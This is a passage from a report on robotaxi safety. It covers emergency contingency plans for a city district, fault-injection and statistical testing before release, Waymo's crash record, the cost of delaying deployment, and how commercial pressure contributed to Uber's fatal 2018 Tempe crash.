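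Japan's Road Traffic Act requires the person supervising a driverless service to notify the fire service after a crash and send somebody to the scene. California had no equivalent duty in August 2026, when Conklin (2026) argued on behalf of the state's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that local crews could be left to deal with the car. In Japan, the local mayor also gives an opinion before the prefecture's public safety commission issues an operating permit.

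Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for consultation with emergency services before the government issues a passenger permit. If the service resembles a taxi service, the local taxi licensing authority must also consent. Because it can refuse, the authority is in a good position to demand a contingency plan before consenting, whereas a Californian city can only ask for one.

The approaches are compatible, and a city would do best to combine California's time limits and geofencing, Germany's duty to act as soon as a car stops, and Japan's duty to send somebody.

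### A plan for one district

Suppose the old centre of a city measures 1.5 by 1.5 kilometres. It has a fire station, a hospital, a tram line and, at busy times, up to 60 robotaxis. These figures are invented, but a real plan would need figures of the same kind.

The company keeps two recovery drivers with electric bicycles in the middle of the district. The furthest corner is 1.5 kilometres away by street, or six minutes at 15 km/h. With two minutes to send the driver out and two to take control of the car, someone can be driving it away within ten minutes.

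A fleet controller at the company runs the plan and can suspend the service without asking a manager. A line officer's only job is to answer emergency calls, and a passenger agent talks to the people in stopped cars. On the public side, the city's duty officer deals with the company, and the fire commander at a scene decides whether a car there should move.

| Trigger | Who acts | Action | Time limit |
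|---|---|---|---|
| A car has stood in a live lane for one minute | Fleet controller | Sends a recovery driver and gives the location to emergency dispatch | 1 minute |
| A fire, police or ambulance crew calls | Line officer | Answers, then moves or immobilises the car as the crew directs | 30 seconds to answer, 3 minutes to act |
| Remote staff cannot move the car | Recovery driver | Drives it to the nearest agreed parking place | Under way within 10 minutes of dispatch |
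| The car cannot be driven | Towing contractor | Removes it, using wheel dollies if the wheels are locked | 30 minutes |
| A stopped car has a passenger | Passenger agent | Speaks to the passenger and stays on the line | 1 minute |
| Fire, gas leak or police cordon | City duty officer | Sends a geofencing message, and the controller confirms when the last car has left | 2 minutes to direct the fleet, 10 to clear the area |
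| More than four cars are stuck, or power or the network fails | Fleet controller | Suspends the service | 5 minutes |

The limit of four comes from the number of recovery drivers. If each recovery takes about 15 minutes including the ride, two drivers can clear four cars in half an hour. A fifth car would wait longer, so the company should stop adding to the queue. A fixed limit is better than relying on the controller's judgement, because a suspension costs the company money and the controller will be tempted to hope that the queue clears by itself.

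During a suspension, the company accepts no new rides. Cars with passengers drop them off at the nearest safe place, and empty cars go to a school car park or a market square, which together hold 60 cars. The service resumes only when the controller and the city's duty officer both agree.

On a slow street, the agent tells passengers to get out on the pavement side. On a fast road, it tells them to stay in the car with their seat belts on until somebody has stopped the traffic, unless there is smoke or rising water. A wheelchair user may be unable to get out, so the recovery driver goes to that car first. If a passenger does not respond, the agent turns up the speaker and then calls an ambulance.

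The company pays for towing and pays the city a fixed fee whenever a public crew has to move one of its cars. It also agrees in advance that firefighters may push a car aside and damage it if they have to.

Some triggers are scheduled events. After the gridlock of 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). For a fireworks display, the district's plan would close the surrounding streets to robotaxis two hours beforehand and keep cars with low batteries out of the district.

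The company and the city practise twice a year. The city picks eight places, the company stops a car at each, and an observer times how long each car stays. With two drivers, the company should clear all eight within an hour. If it takes longer, it runs fewer cars in the district until it passes. In one drill each year, the company switches off the cars' mobile connection. California already requires companies to describe how they test their response plans, for instance with dry runs or tabletop exercises, but it does not require them to practise with the city.

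### The same plan after an earthquake

At 5:30 on a Tuesday afternoon, a strong earthquake knocks out the district's power and mobile network. Sixty robotaxis are on the streets, about half with passengers.

The controller can no longer see the cars, so nobody at the company knows how many are stuck. Fire crews can't get through on the emergency line from their mobile phones, and the voice devices in the cars don't work either. The city's duty officer sends a geofencing message by landline. The controller issues the direction to the fleet within two minutes, as California's rule requires, but none of the cars receive it. Meanwhile, the recovery drivers wait but receive no instructions.

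Every step of the plan that begins with a message has failed. California requires a redundant communications network and a description of what a car will do if it loses its link, but the company chooses the response. The backup network may have lost power along with the first.

The remedy is to settle as much as possible beforehand and store the instructions in the car. A car that has lost its connection for two minutes and detects that traffic signals are out should act as if the company had suspended the service. It should drive to one of the agreed parking places along a stored route that avoids the fire station and the hospital entrance. If rubble blocks the way, it should pull over as far as it can, unlock its doors and play a recorded message for the passenger.

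The override also has to work without a connection. Firefighters could carry a key for it, as they do for lifts. Somebody will eventually steal one, so the key should let the car move only at walking pace. The recovery drivers should report to the fire station whenever the network has been down for ten minutes, and take orders from the commander there.

Suppose 40 cars reach a parking place and 20 get stuck in the road. Two drivers who together clear eight cars an hour need two and a half hours to clear all 20. If six of those cars are between the fire station and the hospital and the drivers start with them, that route is open after 45 minutes. This assumes that both drivers turn up, but they may be hurt or looking for their children. A fire crew with a key might clear the six cars in 20 minutes, but people trapped in buildings elsewhere may need the crew during that time.

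### Who should do the work

At the supervisors' hearing in March 2026, San Francisco officials said that removing robotaxis was not the city's job and that first responders should stick to emergency duties. Waymo's representatives acknowledged this position and agreed that there was too much reliance on first responders, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

Responders removed at least two cars themselves during the blackout, which is a small number. They should have the power to do this, because a firefighter already beside a car can often move it sooner than anyone the company could send. But a city that relies on this is using its fire crews to do the company's work, and it will have the fewest crews to spare when the most cars are stuck. The company should therefore have a duty to make sure responders rarely need to move its cars. AB 1777 gave responders the power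 to move cars but did not require the company to send somebody.

Waymo told the supervisors that it had increased training for its hotline staff and begun to sort problems by urgency. It declined to disclose its staffing figures or how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. Without those durations, the city cannot work out how many recovery drivers to ask for or how much its own crews' help has cost.

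A second law, SB 1246, addresses the missing duty by requiring local support for stranded cars from 2028. It allows fines of up to $10,000, according to International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). The fines apply when a car blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The June version of the bill, which CalMatters summarises, would have made companies send a local technician immediately after a crash or a request from emergency dispatch. It would also have required enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions a company might need at once. Waymo seems to have lacked that capacity in the blackout.

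Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* opposed the bill, arguing that its rigid mandates would interfere with the DMV's rules, which had gone through three rounds of public comment. The objection has some merit where the bill and the rules overlap, as they do on remote staff. It is weaker on local technicians, because all the emergency duties in the DMV's rules can be met remotely.

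The fine is too small to change much by itself. A recovery driver on duty around the clock at $50 an hour would cost about $438,000 a year, as much as 44 maximum fines. A company that cared only about money would hire the driver only if it expected to block emergency crews for over half an hour nearly every week. The fine's 30-minute threshold is also far too long for someone in cardiac arrest. The duty to provide local support should achieve more if regulators check how quickly the support arrives.

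San Francisco may also charge companies. A local law that Supervisor Connie Chan was preparing in July 2026 would recover the city's costs for blocked crews and false emergency reports, according to ABC7 San Francisco. Charging for blocked crews is fair, since they are doing the company's work. A fee for false reports is riskier because a passenger who does not answer is probably asleep but may be unconscious, and remote staff should not have to think about a fee before they call an ambulance.

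## What testing can show before release, and the cost of waiting for it

A contingency plan relies on promises about how the cars will behave. The plan for the old city centre assumes that a robotaxi that has lost its connection will drive itself to the school car park without stopping on the tram tracks. The company can check some of these promises before it releases the car, but what it learns depends on the test.

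### Five ways to test a stop

Before release, the makers of the robotaxi that lost its roof laser in a narrow street could have rehearsed that failure in several ways.

A simulation replaces the street, the traffic and usually the sensors with software. A developer can run the same stop thousands of times overnight, moving the parked cars and the cyclist each time, without endangering anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of the human drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Such results are only reliable if the simulation is realistic. Faults are especially hard to simulate, because a simulated radar fails only in the ways its programmer thought of.

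Tests on a closed track use real brakes, real tyres and foam pedestrians. They can show whether the backup steering engages in time and whether the car holds still on a wet slope. But a test team can set up only a limited number of situations, and the tests don't include people rushing to work.

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose, for instance by unplugging a sensor or cutting the power. Engineers can do it in simulation, on a workbench or on a track. It shows how the car responds to a fault, but not how often that fault will occur. It also covers only the faults that somebody thought to inject.

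Supervised testing on public roads, with a test driver aboard, exposes the car to real roadworks, weather and people. It reveals problems that occur every few thousand miles. These may include needless hard braking, since rear-end collisions made up 58% of the driverless-car crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022, according to research cited by the California State Assembly. When something breaks, the test driver usually takes over before the car can complete its fallback.

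Only driverless trips on public roads test everything together, including the remote staff, the emergency line and the recovery crew. These trips also expose the public to any problems that earlier tests missed.

### What clean miles prove

Suppose a car drives *n* miles without a certain kind of event, such as a fatal crash. If the true rate is *r* events per mile and events happen independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A tester who has seen no events can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that

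*true rate < 3 ÷ n*

California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a test driver. If no dangerous events occur over that distance, we can be 95% confident that the car averages no more than one every 16,667 miles. A car that averages one dangerous event every 50,000 miles has a 37% chance of completing the test without incident. Four thousand such cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would together average 12 dangerous events a day.

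Deaths are much rarer. US roads had 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026). A driverless fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. With one death it would need about 430 million miles, and with two, about 570 million.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, makes this calculation for driverless cars using the 2013 death rate, which was almost the same. It also works out what it would take to answer harder questions.

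| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries | Miles, for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no events occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars are 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

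The mileage in the second row is so high because estimating the death rate to within 20% requires 96 deaths, and safer cars have to drive further before that many people die. Even the 275 million miles would take 100 test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

A hundred cars now seems a small number, since Waymo's California fleet alone covers 275 million miles in about two years. When the software researcher Derek Jones made a similar objection on a mailing list, Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that judging a car already in mass use is a different problem from deciding whether to allow that use. Statistics show that most types of large airliner have had few accidents, but the regulator has to decide whether a new type will be an exception. Strigini and Bev Littlewood had made the general argument in 1993, using aviation as the example.

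Strigini adds that people must weigh clean miles together with their earlier confidence in the car. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that a new car has a flaw that kills someone every million miles. After 50,000 clean miles, they should still put the chance at 9.6%. After 3 million, it falls to about 0.6%. A short road test therefore barely changes the estimate engineers had already formed from design reviews and laboratory work.

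All these figures hold only if the car and its surroundings stay the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that every software update may invalidate the earlier experience. Most updates leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so discarding all earlier experience each time would be too strict. But if an update rewrites the code that chooses where to stop, stops made with the old code are poor evidence of how the new code will perform.

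### Why ordinary miles seldom reach the fallback

The same rule applies to stops. To show that fewer than one minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) in a thousand goes badly, a company needs 3,000 MRMs with none going badly. If a fault forces an MRM every 20,000 miles (an invented figure), the cars have to drive 60 million miles. In 50,000 miles they would have two or three such faults, and the test driver would probably handle those.

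California now makes companies report each time a test driver takes over because a system has failed. The reports will help establish how often faults occur. A developer can then simulate what the car would have done without the driver, but a simulation is weaker evidence than a stop the car actually made on its own.

Injecting faults removes the need for long drives between the 3,000 stops. At ten minutes per stop, including resetting the scene, one car running around the clock would take 500 hours, or about three weeks.

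A company can then combine the two kinds of evidence:

*bad stops per mile = faults per mile × chance that a fault leads to a bad stop*

Road testing measures how often faults occur, and fault injection measures how often a fault leads to a bad stop. If a car has one fault every 20,000 miles and one fault in a thousand leads to a bad stop, there will be one bad stop every 20 million miles. At that rate, a fleet the size of Waymo's in California would have one or two bad stops a quarter. The true figure could be higher, because this estimate leaves out faults that nobody has encountered or imagined.

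### How to build a fault-injection campaign

A campaign starts with a list of faults and a list of awkward places, and pairs them. The engineers also write down what counts as a pass before they see any results. Some invented examples:

| Injected fault | Situation | The car passes if it |
|---|---|---|
| The roof laser goes dead | Single-lane street, another car one second behind | avoids being hit from behind and leaves the lane at the next junction |
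| The front camera keeps repeating an old picture | Approaching a crosswalk | notices within half a second and slows down |
| The driving computer shuts down | A bend at 25 mph | makes a controlled stop in its lane |
| The main power fails | Tram crossing | clears the rails before it stops |
| The map shows the kerb in the wrong place | Just after hitting a dummy | stays still until a person has checked |
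| The data link drops | Passing roadworks on the wrong side of the road | gets out of the oncoming lane unaided |

A frozen camera is harder for the car to detect than a dead one, because the car still receives a plausible picture. Shutting down the computer during a test would probably have exposed the weakness behind Pony.ai's crash in Fremont, whatever had caused the shutdown there. Giving the car a wrong map reproduces one of the errors in the Cruise crash, and a team that had tested this might have learned that the car would drive off with someone underneath.

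A team testing 12 faults in ten places and four kinds of traffic has 480 combinations to simulate. The result may depend on whether the fault occurs a second earlier or later, so the team runs each combination with 50 different timings. At a minute per run, the 24,000 runs take 400 hours on one computer, or four hours on a hundred. Two faults can also occur together, and testing all 66 pairs the same way adds 132,000 runs.

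The team then tests perhaps 300 cases on the track. It chooses the 200 that went worst in simulation and draws another 100 at random to check whether the real car stops where the simulated one did. If it often doesn't, the team has to fix the simulation before trusting the remaining results.

Somebody outside the team should choose some of the faults and keep them secret, because engineers can tune software to pass a known list. The team repeats the simulated part for every new release. The 3 ÷ *n* limit holds only for the mix of faults and streets in the campaign, so 3,000 good stops on wide roads are weak evidence about stops on narrow ones.

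A fleet can fail even if each car passes all these tests. To test the fleet without using any cars, the company can send its helpers 800 simulated requests within three minutes and measure how long they take to answer. A drill like this would have taken Waymo's staff one uncomfortable evening, and the company could have used it before December 2025 to learn how its confirmation checks would work in a blackout.

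### A safety case, and where it can be hollow

No single test can show whether a car is safe enough, so developers combine test results in a safety case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The UN's draft rules of January 2026 centre on the safety case, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley.

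A city might want a company to show that its cars do not block emergency vehicles. No company can prove this, because a broken axle can stop any car in front of a fire engine. The company would have to claim a maximum rate instead, such as less than one delay of over a minute per million miles. Even within that limit, a fleet that drives 33 million miles a quarter could delay emergency vehicles about 33 times a quarter.

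The company might argue that a car can hold up a fire engine by failing to notice it, failing to make way, getting stuck, or driving into an emergency scene. If the company can show that each of these is rare or soon over, the claim holds. The evidence in this example is invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Why it may be hollow |
|---|---|---|
| The car notices a siren in time | It detected 1,990 of 2,000 recorded sirens | The recordings come from open roads, and sound echoes between tall buildings |
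| It makes way | It pulled over and stopped in all 200 track tests | The engine always came from behind on a wide road; in a narrow street, stopping is what blocks it |
| If it is stuck, a person soon moves it | Staff took four minutes on average last year | The average hides the worst evening |
| It keeps out of emergency scenes | All 50 test messages reached the fleet within two minutes | The mobile network was working |

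The argument may be weak in how it combines the rows, even though each looks reasonable on its own. Suppose one car in a thousand is stuck when a fire engine needs to pass, and help is late one time in a hundred. The company multiplies the two and reports a long hold-up in one encounter out of 100,000. That calculation is valid only if the two events are unrelated. In a blackout, whatever strands the cars also delays the help, so the rate of long hold-ups that evening may be closer to one in a thousand, and a larger share of cars will be stuck.

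The list of supporting claims may also be incomplete. A car can park itself across a fire station's driveway without being stuck or missing a siren. A company may also offer a lack of complaints as evidence, but San Francisco's fire department learns of a blocked engine only if an officer writes it up. A reviewer can find much of what is missing or weak by asking, for each piece of evidence, what result would have made the company withdraw the claim, because evidence doesn't support a claim if no result would have counted against it.

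### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% lower, at about three instead of 58. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate.

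The Waymo figures come from crash reports that every operator must file with NHTSA. The human benchmark comes from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more frequent in dense districts.

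Police never hear of about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its crash figure for human drivers to account for them. This correction is an estimate, but the reduction would still be about 74% without it.

Miles without a rider make up nearly half of the California fleet's total, but they can't explain much of the difference. They leave fewer people aboard to get hurt, yet crashes that set off an airbag, which don't depend on anyone being inside, also fell by 82%. If a robotaxi replaces a trip in the passenger's own car, it drives almost twice as far to do the same job. At California's share of empty miles, the reduction per mile with a rider would therefore be about 66%, which is still large.

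The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has checked Waymo's record independently. Its study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers excluded minor scrapes that a human driver would not have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In San Francisco the overall reduction was only 35%, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, but results for a single city clearly depend a good deal on the method.

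Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company. Waymo's record is therefore not evidence about its competitors. IIHS also considers the federal data too poor for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

Critics also dispute the benchmark. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than American drivers is better than nothing but far too low a standard. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, objects to comparing new cars full of safety equipment with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old vehicles. Waymo can partly answer this objection with a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models. That comparison still includes drunk drivers, but it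 is fair to count them when assessing how robotaxis affect a city as a whole, because they are on the road too.

The evidence on average harm is strong. It rests on about 183 injury crashes, enough to estimate Waymo's rate to within roughly 15%, and the gap between Waymo and human drivers is far wider than that. The evidence on deaths is less certain, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare them separately.

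The driving record is weak evidence about rare failures of the whole fleet. A blackout that hits 800 cars is one test of the fleet, however far the cars have driven, so days are a better measure than miles. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, roughly 2,000 days before the end of the data. Even if no fleet-wide failure had occurred in that time, the rate could still be as high as one every 667 days, or about every 22 months, under the 3 ÷ *n* rule. Doubling the fleet would not lower that limit, because it would add miles but no days. One such failure did occur, in December 2025.

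That evening barely appears in the crash data. Waymo counts an unexpected stop only if it leads to a collision, so the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late is missing. Koopman would count blocked fire engines as safety incidents even when nobody gets hurt. He imagines a country where driverless cars have cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Hardly anyone would accept that result, despite the fall in deaths.

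A low average rate of serious injury and death can offset some of the harm from a rare disaster. If a fleet-wide failure had caused twenty more such cases, Waymo's total would have risen from 3 to 23, still well below the 58 expected of human drivers. The danger of such failures is a good reason to test for them, but on these numbers it would not justify taking the cars off the road.

### The cost of waiting

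If robotaxis already hurt fewer people than human drivers do, delaying them leads to more deaths. Kalra and Groves made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared releasing cars for sale when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Their model, which Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe, does not predict the future. The user supplies assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and later, whether owners can upgrade old ones, how much people drive, and how far ordinary cars improve. The model then calculates yearly deaths with and without driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios they ran:

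| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Years until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this pair of scenarios, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths. Waiting did not save lives in the long run under any of the conditions the study explored, and at best the number of deaths was about the same.

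The result depends heavily on the assumption that cars improve by being driven in large numbers. If they could improve as fast without that, waiting would do little harm, but Kalra and Groves found such rapid improvement implausible. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the company achieved this with a few thousand robotaxis rather than millions of privately owned cars. Some driverless experience may be indispensable, but a company can apparently learn a great deal from a fairly small fleet.

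Early release is also hard to put into practice, because showing in advance that a car causes 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would take about 51 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's formula. Kalra acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. A regulator who wants to release cars once they reach that 10% improvement has to rely on other evidence, including tests of how the cars behave when they fail.

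Delaying release for those tests would do far less harm than waiting twenty years. Suppose a new company, whose cars are as safe as Waymo's, delays its first 100 robotaxis by three months to run a fault-injection campaign. At 150 miles a day each, they would have driven 1.35 million miles. If each of those miles had replaced one driven by a human, the delay would result in about four more injury crashes, with roughly a one in four chance that at least one is serious. Other companies' cars would keep driving during the delay, whereas the heavy losses in the RAND scenarios arise because the whole country adopts the cars later.

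Delay does more harm once a fleet is large. Waymo plans to add about 16,000 cars by the end of 2027. On the same assumptions, holding all of them back for a month would mean about 220 more injury crashes, about 14 of them serious. A company should therefore test the fallback while its fleet is small, and rehearse its response to a blackout while the factory is still building the cars. If a regulator demands these tests only after the cars are ready, the resulting delay leads to far more injury crashes than necessary.

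Skipping the tests can cause delay too. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the cars should be released when they were somewhere between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. A survey cited in the Progressive Policy Institute's *Building Trust Through Transparency* (2026) found that only 13% of American drivers would trust a self-driving car to carry them and 61% would be afraid to ride in one.

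After the crash of October 2023, Cruise never regained its permit to drive without a human aboard, and General Motors later stopped funding it. Its 950 cars could have driven about 52 million miles a year. Nobody has shown that they were as safe as Waymo's, but if they were, each lost year meant about 160 more injury crashes, nearly forty times the toll of the new company's three-month campaign. The crash alone might not have ended the service, since California revoked the permit after claims that Cruise had stopped the video before the part where its car dragged the woman. In Wuhan, one evening of stopped cars closed Baidu's service for four months, though police reported no injuries.

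Even if early release saves lives overall, the people who bear the early risk are not always the ones who benefit, which Strigini raises as an ethical question about present and future road users. Pedestrians in 2026 have not agreed to take on risk to help train the cars of 2040. This is hardly a reason to keep robotaxis off the road if they already make pedestrians safer, as Waymo's figures suggest. But it does entitle pedestrians to precautions that add little delay, such as three weeks of test-track trials with deliberately broken sensors.

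## Why product teams may cut testing short

A company may skip three weeks of trials on a test track, even though they cost little compared with a serious crash, because the people who decide on the trials see the cost at once and may never see the benefit.

### Who pays for a test and who gains from it

Managers promise investors a launch date, and rivals notice when the company misses it, but nobody sees the failures that testing prevents. If the makers of the robotaxi in the narrow street had spent an extra month on its backup sensors, the car would have crept to the corner and the fire engine would have driven past, but nobody would have thanked the engineers for the extra work.

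Much of the harm from a blocked street falls on people outside the company. If a stalled car delays a fire truck, the people in the burning building lose most, and the city loses the time its crew spends moving the car. The company loses a fare and may have to pay for a tow.

A company may skip a worthwhile test if it bears only part of the harm from a failure. In a hypothetical case, a test would delay a launch at a cost of $10 million and remove a 5% chance of a failure that does $300 million of harm. On average, the test would avert $15 million of harm, so it is worth running when everyone's losses count. But if the company bears only 40% of the harm, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers, the test would save it an average of $6 million, less than the cost of the delay. The company would gain financially from running the test only if it bore more than two-thirds of the harm.

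The managers of the first company need not be callous. They only have to leave out costs that never appear in its accounts.

A company probably bears more of the harm from some kinds of failure than from others. If its car runs someone over, it can expect a lawsuit and headlines. If its car delays an ambulance by ten minutes and the patient dies, the family will struggle to prove that the delay caused the death. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore test more thoroughly for crashes than for badly placed stops.

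Managers may not bear most of the harm from a failure, even when their company does. In the example, a manager who skips the test launches on time and sees no failure 19 times out of 20. If she skips it for five products, she has a 77% chance of seeing no failures. If she sees none, she may sincerely believe that the test was unnecessary.

A smooth ride, like a launch date, is easy to see. Driving software brakes hard only when the estimated chance of danger passes a threshold. A low threshold makes the car brake for shadows and plastic bags, but with a high one it may not brake for a person. Suppose a car brakes unnecessarily once every 20 miles and meets a real emergency once every 100,000 miles. An executive on a 10-mile demonstration ride has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an emergency. Raising the threshold improves many of the rides people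 watch, but the danger it adds will almost never show up in a demonstration.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Uber's self-driving unit was testing modified Volvos in Tempe, Arizona, each with one employee in the driver's seat. One Sunday evening, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

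The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and driving along the next lane |
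| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer round; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; the software sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the wheel, at 39 mph |

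Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere except at a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed elsewhere. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, partly so that they would watch for jaywalkers, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

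Uber's engineers deliberately suppressed braking because they were worried about false alarms. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second. During that time it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her that the second had begun. If the danger remained and the software could still avoid a collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alarm and slowed only gently, although hard braking would still have softened the impact.

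The braking limits also favoured gentle driving. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, but it could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds to reach, and the car had 1.2 seconds left before impact. A rough calculation from the board's figures suggests that even without the suppression, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and let the braking build up four times as fast. With those settings, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

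Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both systems had radars on the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car missed her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, an ordinary Volvo of the same model also either stopped in time or slowed a great deal. Uber and Volvo had solved the radar and braking problems by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash.

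That left the operator to prevent a crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The board calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record problems on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a simpler tablet, and told the board that this had let it run more cars. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, mostly because someone had reported a possible offence.

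Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no full-time safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, with no experience in that role. The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including the unit's poor risk assessment and supervision, which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture".

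The board mentions that Uber wanted to run more cars, which is the closest it comes to describing commercial pressure. None of its findings mentions a launch date, a bonus or a demonstration.

### The demonstration ride

The evidence of pressure comes from journalists. A November 2018 Business Insider investigation drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. They said the leaders of Uber's self-driving unit feared that the company's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project. The leaders planned to give him a ride in one of its cars around April 2018 and to hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year.

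In November 2017, a member of the product team sent a document that limited the year-end demonstration to one "bad experience" per ride. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They said that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers. A few weeks later, they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

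The limit of one makes sense as a sales tactic. According to the 4brad blog post about the investigation, *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, people at a demonstration will forgive one stupid mistake but not three.

The board and the employees agree that the engineers restricted hard braking. Uber told the board that the reason was false alarms, while the engineers' email cited the danger to other drivers. Only the employees connect the decision to the demonstration, mainly because of the timing and because gentler braking makes the ride smoother. The decision and the demonstration were only two days apart, but the engineers may have been working on the change for weeks. Some employees preferred to blame poor communication, saying that one team would not know another had disabled a feature. Khosrowshahi and the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, played down the story at a staff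 meeting, Business Insider later reported.

The employees' complaint about mileage has better support, because Uber partly accepted it. The unit's total test mileage rose from one million miles in September 2017 to over three million by the time of the crash, according to Business Insider. Uber later wrote in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers prize miles driven without human help, an operator may hesitate to take the wheel when she should. California still counts takeovers that follow a system failure, so some of that pressure may remain.

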